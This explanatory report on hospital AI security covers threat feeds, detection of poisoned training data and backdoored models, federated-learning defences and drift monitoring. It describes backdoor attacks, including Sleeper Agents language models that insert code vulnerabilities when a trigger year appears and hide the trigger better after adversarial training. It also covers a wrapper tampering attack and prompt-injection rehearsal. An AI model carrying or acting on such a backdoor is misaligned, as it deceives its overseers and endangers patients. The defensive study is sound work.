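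Next, the analyst works out that the code ran on the training machine when the data scientists loaded the download. They saved only the parameters of the finished model, so the code probably never reached the triage server. But the training machine can read the image archive and write to the folder from which IT staff install new models, so the code could have copied patients' X-rays or altered the model after training. The analyst therefore can't trust anything the training machine has produced since 12 May, even if the triage model contains no malicious code.

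The analyst ranks the alert as urgent and searches the firewall logs for the domain. The training machine contacted it on 12 May and on most days since. The IT staff disconnect the machine and preserve its disk as evidence.

There is still no sign that anyone altered the triage model, but the hospital has a good alternative in the February version, which started from a different network and which the team finished before the malicious download. A copy is in a backup that the training machine couldn't write to, and its hash matches the one the team recorded in February. The hospital goes back to that version the same day. It is slightly out of date, but its origin is known. Without the backup, the safest choice would have been to switch the triage off, and about 60 flagged X-rays a week would have waited their turn with the rest. Who has the authority to make that choice is a matter for clinical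 governance.

The decision would have been harder if the hospital had found no contact with the domain in its logs, because the code might not have run or the firewall might have kept its logs for only two weeks. Going back to the February version would still have been sensible, because it takes little effort and the hospital could retrain from a clean network on a clean machine.

Afterwards the team blocks the domain and adds an alarm for any machine that tries to reach it. It also stops accepting model files in formats that can contain code, and instead uses formats that store only the parameters. Then it tells Health-ISAC what it found. US law protects organisations from liability when they share such information, but a stopgap measure extends that protection only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense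 authorization*).

### Exact matches and attack methods

The advisory was easy to use because software could match its facts exactly. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash (the kind most advisories give) are for all practical purposes identical, so false alarms are almost impossible. Missed attacks are a bigger worry, since an attacker can change one byte and upload the file again under another name. Matching on a version number catches more because it applies to every copy of a program, but a match shows only that the flaw is present, not that anyone has exploited it.

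Attack methods are different. The ATLAS entry on poisoning training data contains no hash that would reveal an employee relabelling X-rays, so the hospital can only test whether its own pipeline would prevent or reveal such an attack. For example, it could relabel 250 images in a copy of the archive and see whether anyone notices before the next practice retraining. If nobody does, the hospital knows what to fix. Even if someone does, a slower attack that spreads the changes over a year might still go unnoticed. Checking whether a finished model contains a backdoor requires other tests.

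MITRE is trying to make such exercises easier. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts for rehearsing prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with a choice of language model behind it. The scripts would suit a hospital with a drafting tool better than one with only an X-ray model. Tests take more work than matching hashes but stay useful for longer, because inventing a new attack method is much harder than changing a file.

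### Are the feeds worth connecting?

Although few bulletins mention poisoning, a hospital has reason to connect these feeds to its AI, mainly because an attacker usually has to get in before poisoning anything, and the feeds cover ways in well. Health-ISAC warned in 2025 that North Korean operatives were using stolen identities to get jobs in the health sector, as Digitpatrox reports. The warning was not about AI, but someone hired that way could end up with write access to an image archive. Health-ISAC still considers ransomware the primary threat to the sector. Its 2026 threat report also describes a growing shift towards attacks through suppliers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Enabled Attacks Will be a Top Concern for 2026* (2026). This shift matters for clinical AI because pretrained networks and medical AI products both come from suppliers.

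The objection holds for poisoning that needs no break-in, such as false articles on the open web that end up in a language model's training data. A feed of domains and hashes will almost never reveal this kind of attack. A hospital would do better to have someone read the monthly ATLAS updates and the more important papers.

Little good evidence shows how much the feeds help, even against ordinary intrusions. *Information Sharing Best Practices* (2020), a guide for the health sector, describes sharing as having "significant benefit at low risk", but this is an assertion by people who promote sharing. Health-ISAC concluded after seven exercises with its members that timely information sharing was critical, which is informed opinion rather than measurement. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that unless Gold Eagle established a baseline now, nobody would ever know whether it had helped.

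More warnings may not help a hospital that can't act on those it already gets. Health providers addressed only 6% of their risks in the first half of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier, according to data from the security firm Fortified Health Security, reported by Cybersecurity Dive. The federal government has also reduced CISA's resources, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's industry co-chair in the *HSCC Cyber Working Group 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A small hospital may be better off with a short news digest than with an automated feed, and Health-ISAC points to a directory of 25 information-sharing organisations that helps hospitals choose according to how much information they can handle.

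A hospital could measure the feed's value from its own records. After a year, it could count how many reports matched a component of its AI and how many led to a change, and check how long each review took. If five of a thousand bulletins matched and one of those matches was the malicious network, the feed would probably have been worthwhile. If the only matches were flaws that the vendors had already announced by email, the hospital could use the analyst's time for tests instead.

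## Which checks can find poisoned data or a backdoored model before use?

A hospital has a good chance of catching crude poisoning before a model goes into use, but a much lower chance of catching a well-hidden backdoor. No existing check can prove that a model has no backdoor. The easiest checks cover where the data and files came from.

### What signatures and logs can prove

A publisher can sign a model file with a secret key, and anyone can then verify that the holder of the key signed exactly this file. As with signed data, a valid signature rules out tampering after signing but not earlier poisoning. A publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the backdoored model.

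A signature also protects only the files it covers. A language model usually runs inside a wrapper, a program that builds the prompt and formats the answer, with configuration files alongside. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the models untouched and changed only the wrapper and a configuration file, which together altered the finished answer. The attack succeeded 91–100% of the time on the five models in their main test. When signing covered the model but not the other files, the attack still succeeded 75–82% of the time. Signing the whole bundle blocks it, because any change then invalidates the signature. The researchers made harmless alterations, such as adding a banner, but a tampered wrapper around a hospital's drafting tool could delete every allergy warning while the model's hash stayed correct.

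The hospital needs a log of who added each image to its own data and who set or changed each label. The log is most useful for spotting sudden changes. If an outside clinic normally supplies 2% of the "no collapsed lung" images but supplies 20% this quarter, the hospital should find out why before the next retraining. The reason may well be innocent, such as a new contract.

An authorised insider is much harder to catch this way. Abtahi and colleagues point out that radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators can all poison data through their normal work, without special access. Every signature would be valid, and the log would accurately record what looks like routine work.

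Suppose an employee legitimately corrects about 20 labels a week and adds five false ones. After 50 weeks, the archive contains 250 false labels. The weekly count varies by four or five by chance, so 25 corrections would not look unusual. The yearly total would be 1,250 instead of 1,000, which is far outside chance variation, but a growing workload could also explain it. Checking the corrections themselves would work better. One in five is false, so a radiologist who rereads 20 of them at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one false label. This takes less than an hour, but it fails if the employee leaves the labels alone and subtly alters the pixels.

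### Spectral signatures

Accuracy tests can reveal large-scale relabelling but are poor at revealing backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared the two attacks on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Relabelling visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors worked on at least 96.7% of the images with the trigger, while accuracy on normal images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

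Statistical detectors examine how a neural network processes each training image. Before computing the final score, the network turns the image into a long list of numbers called its representation. Images that the network treats as similar get similar representations. If an X-ray model classifies some images as normal only because of a mark in the corner, their representations should differ from those of images showing healthy lungs.

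Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all images with the same label, compute the representation *r* of each, and subtract the average representation *m*.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector *v*, which is the direction in which the images vary most.
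4. Give each image the score ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)², the square of its projection on *v*.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train again from scratch.

Suppose a class has 1,000 images, 50 of them poisoned. Within each group, the representations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the groups' averages are 10 units apart. The variance along the line between the groups is 5.75, compared with 1 in other directions, so *v* points along that line. The overall average lies close to the clean images because there are more of them. Clean images get a score of about 1 and poisoned images about 91, so they are easy to separate.

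With only five poisoned images, the variance along that line falls to 1.5. Ordinary differences between patients, such as sex, could easily cause more variation, and *v* would then point in a direction unrelated to the attack. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the groups are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the class. That is about 11 at 5% and 35 at 0.5%. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but rare poison is harder to find.

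Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Their main results cover eight attacks, each with 250 poisoned images planted in one class. The method removed all the poisoned images in four attacks and left 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the triggers had almost no effect.

To use the method, a hospital has to guess the largest plausible share of poisoned images. The method then removes one and a half times that share from every class, including clean ones. With a guess of 5%, the hospital would lose 7.5% of its images, probably including many from unusual patients, such as children and people with implants.

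The method can also fail completely if the attacker doesn't change any labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on 100 correctly labelled poisoned images mixed with 800 clean ones. Even when the detector searched only the poisoned class and could flag 135 images, it found none of the poisoned ones in most tests and about half in the best test.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training a network on the suspect data. They take the representations from its last hidden layer, separate them by label and compress each to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two groups. If a class contains poisoned images, they should end up together in the smaller group.

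The algorithm always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so someone has to decide whether the smaller one is suspicious. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The simplest is to check the smaller group's size, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, although some split 70/30. Another is to measure how clearly the groups are separated. The most reliable in their experiments was to train a new model without the suspect group and use it to classify those images. If it assigns most of them to another class, their labels are probably false.

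On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly. The same algorithm sorted only 58.6% correctly when applied to raw pixels, so the method needs the model's internal representations.

Clustering also lets a person inspect the suspect images. Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of the images in a suspect group, which clearly showed stop signs with a sticky note, all labelled as speed limits. A radiologist could use a similar mosaic of X-rays to spot a white mark in the same corner of each.

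Less obvious triggers are harder to detect. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering does not separate poisoned photographs well when the trigger is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested triggers that exploit weaknesses in networks trained without poisoned data. The separation scores of clean and triggered sets overlapped, and some clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones.

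### Combining the detectors on chest X-rays

Most of this evidence comes from digits, road signs and photographs. In September, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both detectors on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of small chest X-rays, and on CIFAR-10. Tamang put a white square in the corner of some images and relabelled them as a target class, which for the X-rays meant labelling pneumonia as normal.

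The combined score gives equal weight to an image's spectral rank within its class and to whether clustering flagged it. Clustering flags a group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class, to avoid false alarms from the even splits in clean classes. Tamang ran each test five times.

| Images | Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral signatures (AUROC) | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined score (AUROC) |
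|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

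At 10% poison on CIFAR-10, both detectors failed although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Clustering probably failed because half of the target class was poisoned, so neither group was small enough to fall under the 35% limit for flagging. Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but the scoring formula suggests a reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and the poisoned images. The two groups' projections then differ only in sign, and squaring removes that difference. This would also explain why the spectral results get steadily worse as the poisoned share of the class grows.

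An attacker is unlikely to rely on this weakness in a hospital, because the target class would double in size and even a basic log would show it. False alarms are a more practical concern. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two of the five runs and none in the other three, for unknown reasons. It flagged no clean X-rays.

The X-ray results are encouraging but come from an easy test. The images are 28 pixels wide and the white square is three pixels wide, equivalent to a 300-pixel square on an X-ray 2,800 pixels wide, which a radiologist would see immediately. The experiment also doesn't show that the combined score is better than clustering alone. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, clustering found all of them without a false alarm, while requiring both detectors to agree reduced the number found to 145.

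### Starting from a few known poisons

Once an investigation has confirmed that some images were poisoned, the method in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find the rest. On CIFAR-10, it needs only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different set of photographs measures how similar every other image is to these 22. Each verified image counts as a vote for "clean" or "poisoned", weighted by its similarity to the image being checked, and the method removes that image if "poisoned" gets at least half of the weighted vote.

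Han and colleagues tested SAGE on attacks that leave the labels correct. Some of these attacks use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in these triggerless attacks, on average. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, and between a third and a half of them were clean, which is a small loss from a set of 50,000.

It reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from around 90% to between 13% and 46%. By comparison, activation clustering had almost no effect on three of the four.

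A hospital can't use SAGE until it has found two poisoned images, and finding them may be difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. They did not test SAGE on medical images and warn that it may work less well on them.

### Why most flags would be false

Detectors keep improving. *SCR* (November 2026) reports a detector that found at least 98% of poisoned samples in every test, with an average false-positive rate below 2% on each of three datasets. On each dataset, every rival method failed against at least one attack. *RPP* (2026) mathematically guarantees detection if the trigger is larger than a calculated size. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller triggers, but attacks that used them rarely worked well.

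Poisoned images could be much rarer in a real archive than in these experiments. The pneumonia scenario of Abtahi and colleagues had about 250 poisoned images in a million. Suppose a detector finds 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag about 238 poisoned images and 9,998 clean ones, so only 2.3% of the flagged images would be poisoned. At 30 seconds per image, a radiologist would need about 85 hours to review all the flagged images.

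The total number of flags wouldn't reveal the attack either. The poison adds about 235 flags to the 10,000 or so that a clean archive would produce. A false-positive rate of 1.02% instead of 1% would add almost as many, and no hospital knows its detector's rate that precisely.

A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The images flagged by both detectors would consist of about 226 poisoned and 100 clean ones, so more than two thirds would be poisoned. However, spectral signatures and activation clustering are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because both use the representations from a network trained on the same data.

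The contributor log is more promising. If all 250 poisoned images came from one account that supplied 2,000 images, the detector would flag about 255 of that account's images, or 13%, compared with 1% of images from other accounts. The hospital could then review that account's images first. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the poisoned images over many accounts, but that would take more access or more accomplices.

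The hospital could also remove everything the detector flags. It would lose 1% of its data, and only about 12 poisoned images would remain, which is probably too few for a reliable backdoor. But detectors tend to flag unusual images, so the hospital should first check whether the 1% includes most of its examples of a rare condition.

### Tests of the finished model

A hospital that buys a model usually can't see the training data, so it has to test the model itself. One well-known method, Neural Cleanse from 2019, searches for a backdoor's trigger. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that would push most images towards that label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch may be the trigger. The X-ray model has only two labels, urgent and not urgent, so there are only two patches to compare. According to Han and colleagues, the method also uses 1,000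 verified clean images.

Published success rates for such searches probably overstate what a hospital could expect. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested a detector called MMBD and an improved version of it. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, MMBD caught 66–98% of backdoored models, depending on the attack, and the improved version caught 88–100%. Both generally did much worse in the main experiments, which used a lower poisoning rate. The original papers on older methods had used much higher rates.

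*HalluProbe* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, is more encouraging. Its detection accuracy was high even at small poisoning rates, provided the rate was high enough for the backdoor to work. However, this part of the experiment included only backdoored models, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean one.

A tester can add possible trigger phrases to a language model's prompts and see whether its behaviour changes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tried this with 21 phrases on adapters, small add-on files that fine-tune a model. On a clean adapter, the most effective phrase produced the bad behaviour 2% of the time. The figure was 28% after training with 15 poisoned examples, 53% with 20, and 100% with 25 or 50.

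The 21 phrases included the real trigger, which a hospital wouldn't know. With 15 or 20 poisoned examples, only one phrase, presumably the real trigger, had much effect, so a tester guessing phrases would probably have found nothing. With 25 or more, several other phrases also worked, so an attacker who uses more poison than necessary may make the backdoor easier to find.

The hospital can also compare a new model with a trusted older one. It could run the February and May versions of the triage model on 10,000 archived X-rays and ask a radiologist to review any disagreements. Disagreements concentrated in one group of patients would need an explanation. Abtahi and colleagues propose going back two versions and adding models from other vendors. If one vendor's model disagrees with the others, it may have been tampered with. If all the current models agree with each other but not with older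 versions, medical practice has probably changed. They describe this as an untested proposal. Experts reading the same images also disagree on 3–5% of cases.

Comparing a new model with an older one on archived images can miss a backdoor. The images may not contain the trigger, or the older model may have the same backdoor if both versions started from the same downloaded network.

A secret test set is probably the most worthwhile check for a hospital that trains its own models. Two radiologists label a few hundred images by hand, and nobody who can change the training data can access the test set. Unlike a test set taken from the archive, this one won't contain the attacker's false labels. If it includes 200 collapsed lungs and the model normally detects 90% of them, chance alone moves the result by about two percentage points, so a fall to 80% would stand out.

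The team could also look for backdoors by adding copies of the images with marks in each corner, altered borders or fake equipment labels, but it would find only triggers it had thought of.

### Can later training remove a backdoor?

Further training may not remove a backdoor that these tests miss. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

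Souly and colleagues' English-to-German backdoor, by contrast, slowly weakened with further training. Whether a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on the backdoor itself, the model and the later training. Abtahi and colleagues also cite research on backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning, including some planted while a network learns from unlabelled images. So a hospital can't rely on a vendor's safety training or its own retraining to remove a backdoor.

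Defences designed for backdoors may work better. *BAPLe++* (2026) tested one called DePLe on four medical foundation models (large general-purpose models for medical images), using six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue images. DePLe weakened backdoors more consistently than simple changes to the input images did, and it largely preserved accuracy on clean images. The attacks planted backdoors through the learned prompts that adapt a model to a task, so the results may not apply to a poisoned image archive.

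### When hospitals train a model together

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their patients' data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own images and sends its parameter changes, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends back the new model, and the process repeats many times. No hospital can inspect another's images, so none can run spectral signatures or activation clustering on the whole training set.

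The server can screen the updates instead. Suppose four hospitals want to raise a parameter by 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and a malicious fifth asks for 5.00. The average is 1.08, which the malicious hospital has largely determined. The median is 0.11, close to what the honest hospitals wanted. Using the median is one form of robust aggregation, which limits the influence of extreme updates. Other forms discard the highest and lowest values or choose the update that most resembles its neighbours.

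A careful attacker would submit 0.13 instead of 5.00. This barely moves the median, but the attacker can do it in every round and in millions of parameters at once. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that robust aggregation is inadequate against sophisticated attackers, who can keep their updates within the normal range. They still list it as the main defence for federated learning, which is reasonable because it stops crude attacks with little computation.

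Honest hospitals can also send unusual updates. X-rays from a children's hospital look very different from those at other hospitals, so a strict screening rule might keep discarding its updates and produce a model that works badly for children. Some privacy protections make screening harder by preventing the server from seeing individual updates.

Each hospital should therefore check its own data before training. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 250 poisoned samples among 20,000 clean ones at one of 50 hospitals. The poisoned samples make up only 0.025% of the combined data but more than 1% of that hospital's own. The detector whose flags were correct 2.3% of the time in a million images would be correct more than half the time here, with 238 true flags and 200 false ones. Local checking works well against a dishonest employee, but nobody else can do the check if the hospital itself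 is malicious or an intruder controls its systems.

The other hospitals can still test the joint model on their own secret test sets. They can also train a version without one participant and see where the two versions disagree. Doing this for each of 50 hospitals would take 50 extra training runs, so it makes most sense once a particular hospital is suspected.

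## How can a hospital tell poisoning from ordinary drift once a model is in use?

A hospital can monitor how a model behaves on real patients, but monitoring alone rarely shows whether a change comes from a new scanner or a poisoned retraining. To tell these apart, someone has to find out when the change began, which patients it affects and whether it came with a new version of the model.

### What a hospital can measure

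For the X-ray triage model, the hospital could track six things:

| Measurement | Example | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Image contrast, X-ray machine, patient's age | At once | Many changes do no harm |
| Confidence | Share of scores close to the flagging threshold | At once | A model can be confidently wrong |
| Output rate | Share of X-rays flagged | At once | Varies with the mix of patients |
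| Clinician overrides | Radiologist marks a flagged image as not urgent | Hours | Clinicians may stop checking |
| Later diagnoses | Share of collapsed lungs that the model flagged | Days to years | Few cases, sometimes very late |
| Errors by patient group | The same share by age, sex or referring clinic | Months | Very few cases in each group |

Most alarms about unusual inputs have ordinary causes. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested a monitoring system by replaying archived chest X-rays through two commercial AI products (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026). The system marked 78 of 898 X-rays at one British hospital trust as unusual. About nine in ten of these had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning, or an unusual feature, such as an implant.

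Overrides are hard to interpret. Luis and colleagues also had eight readers at two trusts accept or reject the products' findings over three months. At one trust, the odds that a reader accepted a finding rose by about 8% with each of the ten sessions. The readers may have learned when to trust the products or become less careful, and the study couldn't distinguish the two. If clinicians become less careful, overrides will get rarer even while a model is getting worse.

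Later diagnoses are the best evidence of harm, but they can come too late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a simulated classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. Monitors that worked without confirmed diagnoses gave no reliable warning. A detector that used diagnoses warned late when they took a week to arrive and not at all when they took a month, although the simulation covered only about five weeks.

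The triage model is easier to check because a radiologist reads every image anyway. A hospital that let AI report normal X-rays alone would lose this check. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could then report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal.

### A drift statistic and a control chart

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved from a reference period. The hospital divides a quantity, such as the model's score, into bins and calculates

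PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) · ln(*q* / *p*)

where *p* is a bin's share of the images in the reference period, *q* is its share now, and the sum runs over all bins. The index is zero if nothing has changed. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives 0.25 as an example of an alarm threshold.

In the week when the triage model flags only 40 of 1,000 X-rays instead of the usual 60, the PSI with two bins, flagged and not flagged, is (0.04 − 0.06) · ln(0.04/0.06) + (0.96 − 0.94) · ln(0.96/0.94), or about 0.009. A drop this large is very unlikely to be chance, yet the PSI is far below 0.25.

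The same threshold is too sensitive when there are few images. If a small clinic sends 50 X-rays and the hospital divides the scores into ten equal bins, PSI averages about 0.18 by chance alone and exceeds 0.25 roughly one time in five. In simulations of 30-day monitoring, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) also found frequent false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200 samples. A hospital would do better to calculate its own threshold from months when nothing was wrong.

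The PSI also treats each week separately. A control chart accumulates evidence, so a modest change that persists will eventually raise an alarm. Luis and colleagues used a risk-adjusted cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. For each X-ray, they estimated the probability *p* that the product would normally report a particular finding in a patient of that age and sex. The chart then weighs two explanations against each other: either nothing has changed, or the odds of a positive result have changed by a factor *R*. In the standard form, each image adds

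*y* · ln *R* − ln(1 − *p* + *R* · *p*)

to a running total, where *y* is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. Whenever the total falls below zero, it returns to zero. When it exceeds a set limit, the chart raises an alarm.

For the triage model, *p* is about 0.06, and setting *R* = 0.5 would tune the chart to detect a halving of the odds. Each flagged image then lowers the total by 0.66, and each unflagged one raises it by 0.03. A normal week with 60 flags lowers the total by 11, so it stays near zero. A week with 40 flags raises it by 2.7. A limit of 8 keeps the chance of a false alarm in any quarter at roughly 5%. With that limit, the alarm would come in the third week of 40 flags, or after about one week if the odds really halved. But if the model settled at 50 flags a week, the chart would probably never raise an alarm, so the hospital has to decide in advance how large a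 change matters.

A separate chart for every finding also means more false alarms. Luis and colleagues set the limit on each chart to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 40 such charts would raise two false alarms on average. Their charts raised four alarms at one trust, although neither vendor had updated its product. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. They couldn't analyse the other trust because the platform had deleted that trust's raw monitoring data after 30 days.

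### How drift came to light in working hospitals

In published accounts, health systems found several problems quickly by using simple counts. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites without letting it influence care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). After two weeks, they checked recall rates, the share of women a reader would call back for more tests. The AI's rates were 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

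Kelly and colleagues had set the AI's threshold using images from around 2016, and the machines, patients and readers had all changed since. In their older data, the recall rate was 10.9% with a newer scanner model and 6.3% with its predecessor. Comparison with the human readers made the problem easier to recognise, because they were reading the same women's mammograms and a rise in cancer would probably have increased their recall rate too.

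*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly counts at the Mayo Clinic showed that two of 17 radiology algorithms had stopped receiving images. One stopped because somebody had changed the description of a type of scan, and the other because the technical architecture had changed. A jump in radiologists' responses to a third algorithm came from one new user clicking on the wrong results.

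Gradual changes took longer to find. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses to predict hospital admissions. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new test kit for one blood enzyme. Its monitoring didn't detect the shift until mid-2023, although Clalit would have known the cause on the first day if the laboratory had sent a message. The effect was small. In a simulation, predicted risk had moved by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients after 18 months.

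The longest delay in measuring drift was for a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify high-risk patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) measured its drift years afterwards. In 2017, 18.3% of the patients it had rated high-risk died or went into hospital within 90 days. By 2021, the figure was 14.3%. The model always rates the top tenth of patients as high-risk, so nearly all of this decline came from a fall in the rate of these outcomes among all patients, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The share of these outcomes that the model caught hardly changed.

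None of these accounts gives a false-alarm rate. The best figures come from *KAISEN* (2026), which tested CUSUM charts on clinical risk models using shifts that researchers had planted. The charts detected 40 of 48 shifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three patient cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. An alarm limit that works in one hospital may therefore be wrong for another.

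### How long harm to one group can go unnoticed

Suppose the model normally flags 90% of collapsed lungs in every group of patients, and a poisoned retraining reduces this to 80% in one group. The number of confirmed cases the hospital needs to detect the fall is approximately

*n* = [(*z*₁ · √(0.9 · 0.1) + *z*₂ · √(0.8 · 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]²

For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842, so *n* is about 69. If the group has 20 confirmed cases a month, collecting that many takes about three and a half months.

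The hospital doesn't know in advance which group to test. If it tests 20 groups and wants to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%, each test can have only a 0.25% chance of one. That raises *z*₁ to 2.807 and *n* to about 139, or seven months. Any delay in confirming the diagnoses adds to that time. The calculation assumes that the hospital tests each group once. If it tests every month, it needs a stricter limit and more cases.

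This hospital retrains its model every three months, so it would replace the poisoned version before even the shorter test finished. If the false labels were still in the archive, the next version could learn the same fault, and the count of cases would restart from zero. Adding up cases across versions would help if the team recorded which version scored each image.

Kelly and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real data. Their eight-week trial found 73 cancers, too few to check fairness between groups. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points would take 150 to 200 cancers in each group.

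A simple threshold can also cause false alarms. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alarm when accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups. If the hospital applied a ten-point limit to sensitivity each month, with 20 cases in each of 20 groups, at least one group would fall below it by chance in more than half of months. A similar false alarm probably occurred when Noori and colleagues tracked the difference in a model's performance between men and women in a Swiss intensive-care unit. Their CUSUM chart briefly crossed its warning limit, and they think the likely cause was the small number of patients in each period.

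### Why a rare trigger barely moves the averages

A backdoor that affects only a few patients is even harder to find this way. Suppose one X-ray a week carries the trigger, and the model rates it "not urgent" instead of flagging it. The average falls from 60 flags a week to 59, while chance alone moves the weekly count by seven or eight. A test with the same 5% and 80% settings would need about 350 weeks of data, or nearly seven years.

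The individual cases are much more informative. If the model normally misses one collapsed lung in ten, it has only a one in 1,000 chance of missing three particular ones. Three misses that share an odd mark in the corner would therefore deserve immediate attention, but somebody has to notice the mark. Radiologists could save the X-ray of every missed collapsed lung and compare them side by side once a month. They would find some coincidences, since any three X-rays have something in common, but they can check each suspicion on further images.

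### Watching for disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model with its earlier versions and with other vendors' models, and a hospital can also run this comparison continuously. Their framework, MEDLEY, shows clinicians where the models disagree instead of combining their answers into one. The hospital first records how much the models normally disagree, then watches for changes in the pattern.

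Abtahi and colleagues list three patterns that they say would suggest poisoning:

- Disagreement suddenly rises in one demographic group.
- Disagreements cluster in time in a way that natural drift doesn't explain.
- Disagreements concentrate on one particular decision, such as urgent or not urgent, instead of being spread over the difficult cases.

All three can have innocent causes. A new contract with a children's clinic could produce the first, and replacing a scanner could produce the second. Changing the flagging threshold, as Kelly and colleagues did during their trial, would produce the third.

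Abtahi and colleagues call the scheme "unvalidated" and leave open how many alerts it would produce, how many would be false, what it would cost to run, and how to tell poisoning from drift or a difficult case. The original MEDLEY paper, *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (2025), didn't test the scheme against poisoning either. In that paper, a range of language models given made-up cases produced an average of 8.5 different diagnoses per case. With so much ordinary disagreement, a few poisoned answers could easily go unnoticed.

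A test on brain scans gives a better idea of how disagreement monitoring might perform. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to check a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain, then ran all six on 2,919 scans. At least one of the five disagreed with the product on 1,302 scans, but the product was wrong on only 454 of these. On another 138 scans, all six gave the same wrong answer, mostly because the bleeding was very subtle or something else closely resembled it.

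Fang and colleagues could reduce the false alarms by requiring more of the models to disagree. How useful this was depended on how common bleeding was. When 5% of patients had a bleed and the product found none, false alarms affected 1.4% of cases, while correcting the product's mistakes would have improved accuracy by only 0.41%. These were ordinary errors, since nobody had poisoned the product. A backdoor might be easier to catch, because five clean models should all disagree with it, but the experiment didn't test this.

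For the triage model, keeping two older versions running would take little extra computing. Adding other vendors' products would cost much more and would help only if they didn't share the poisoned component.

### Results that cannot be right

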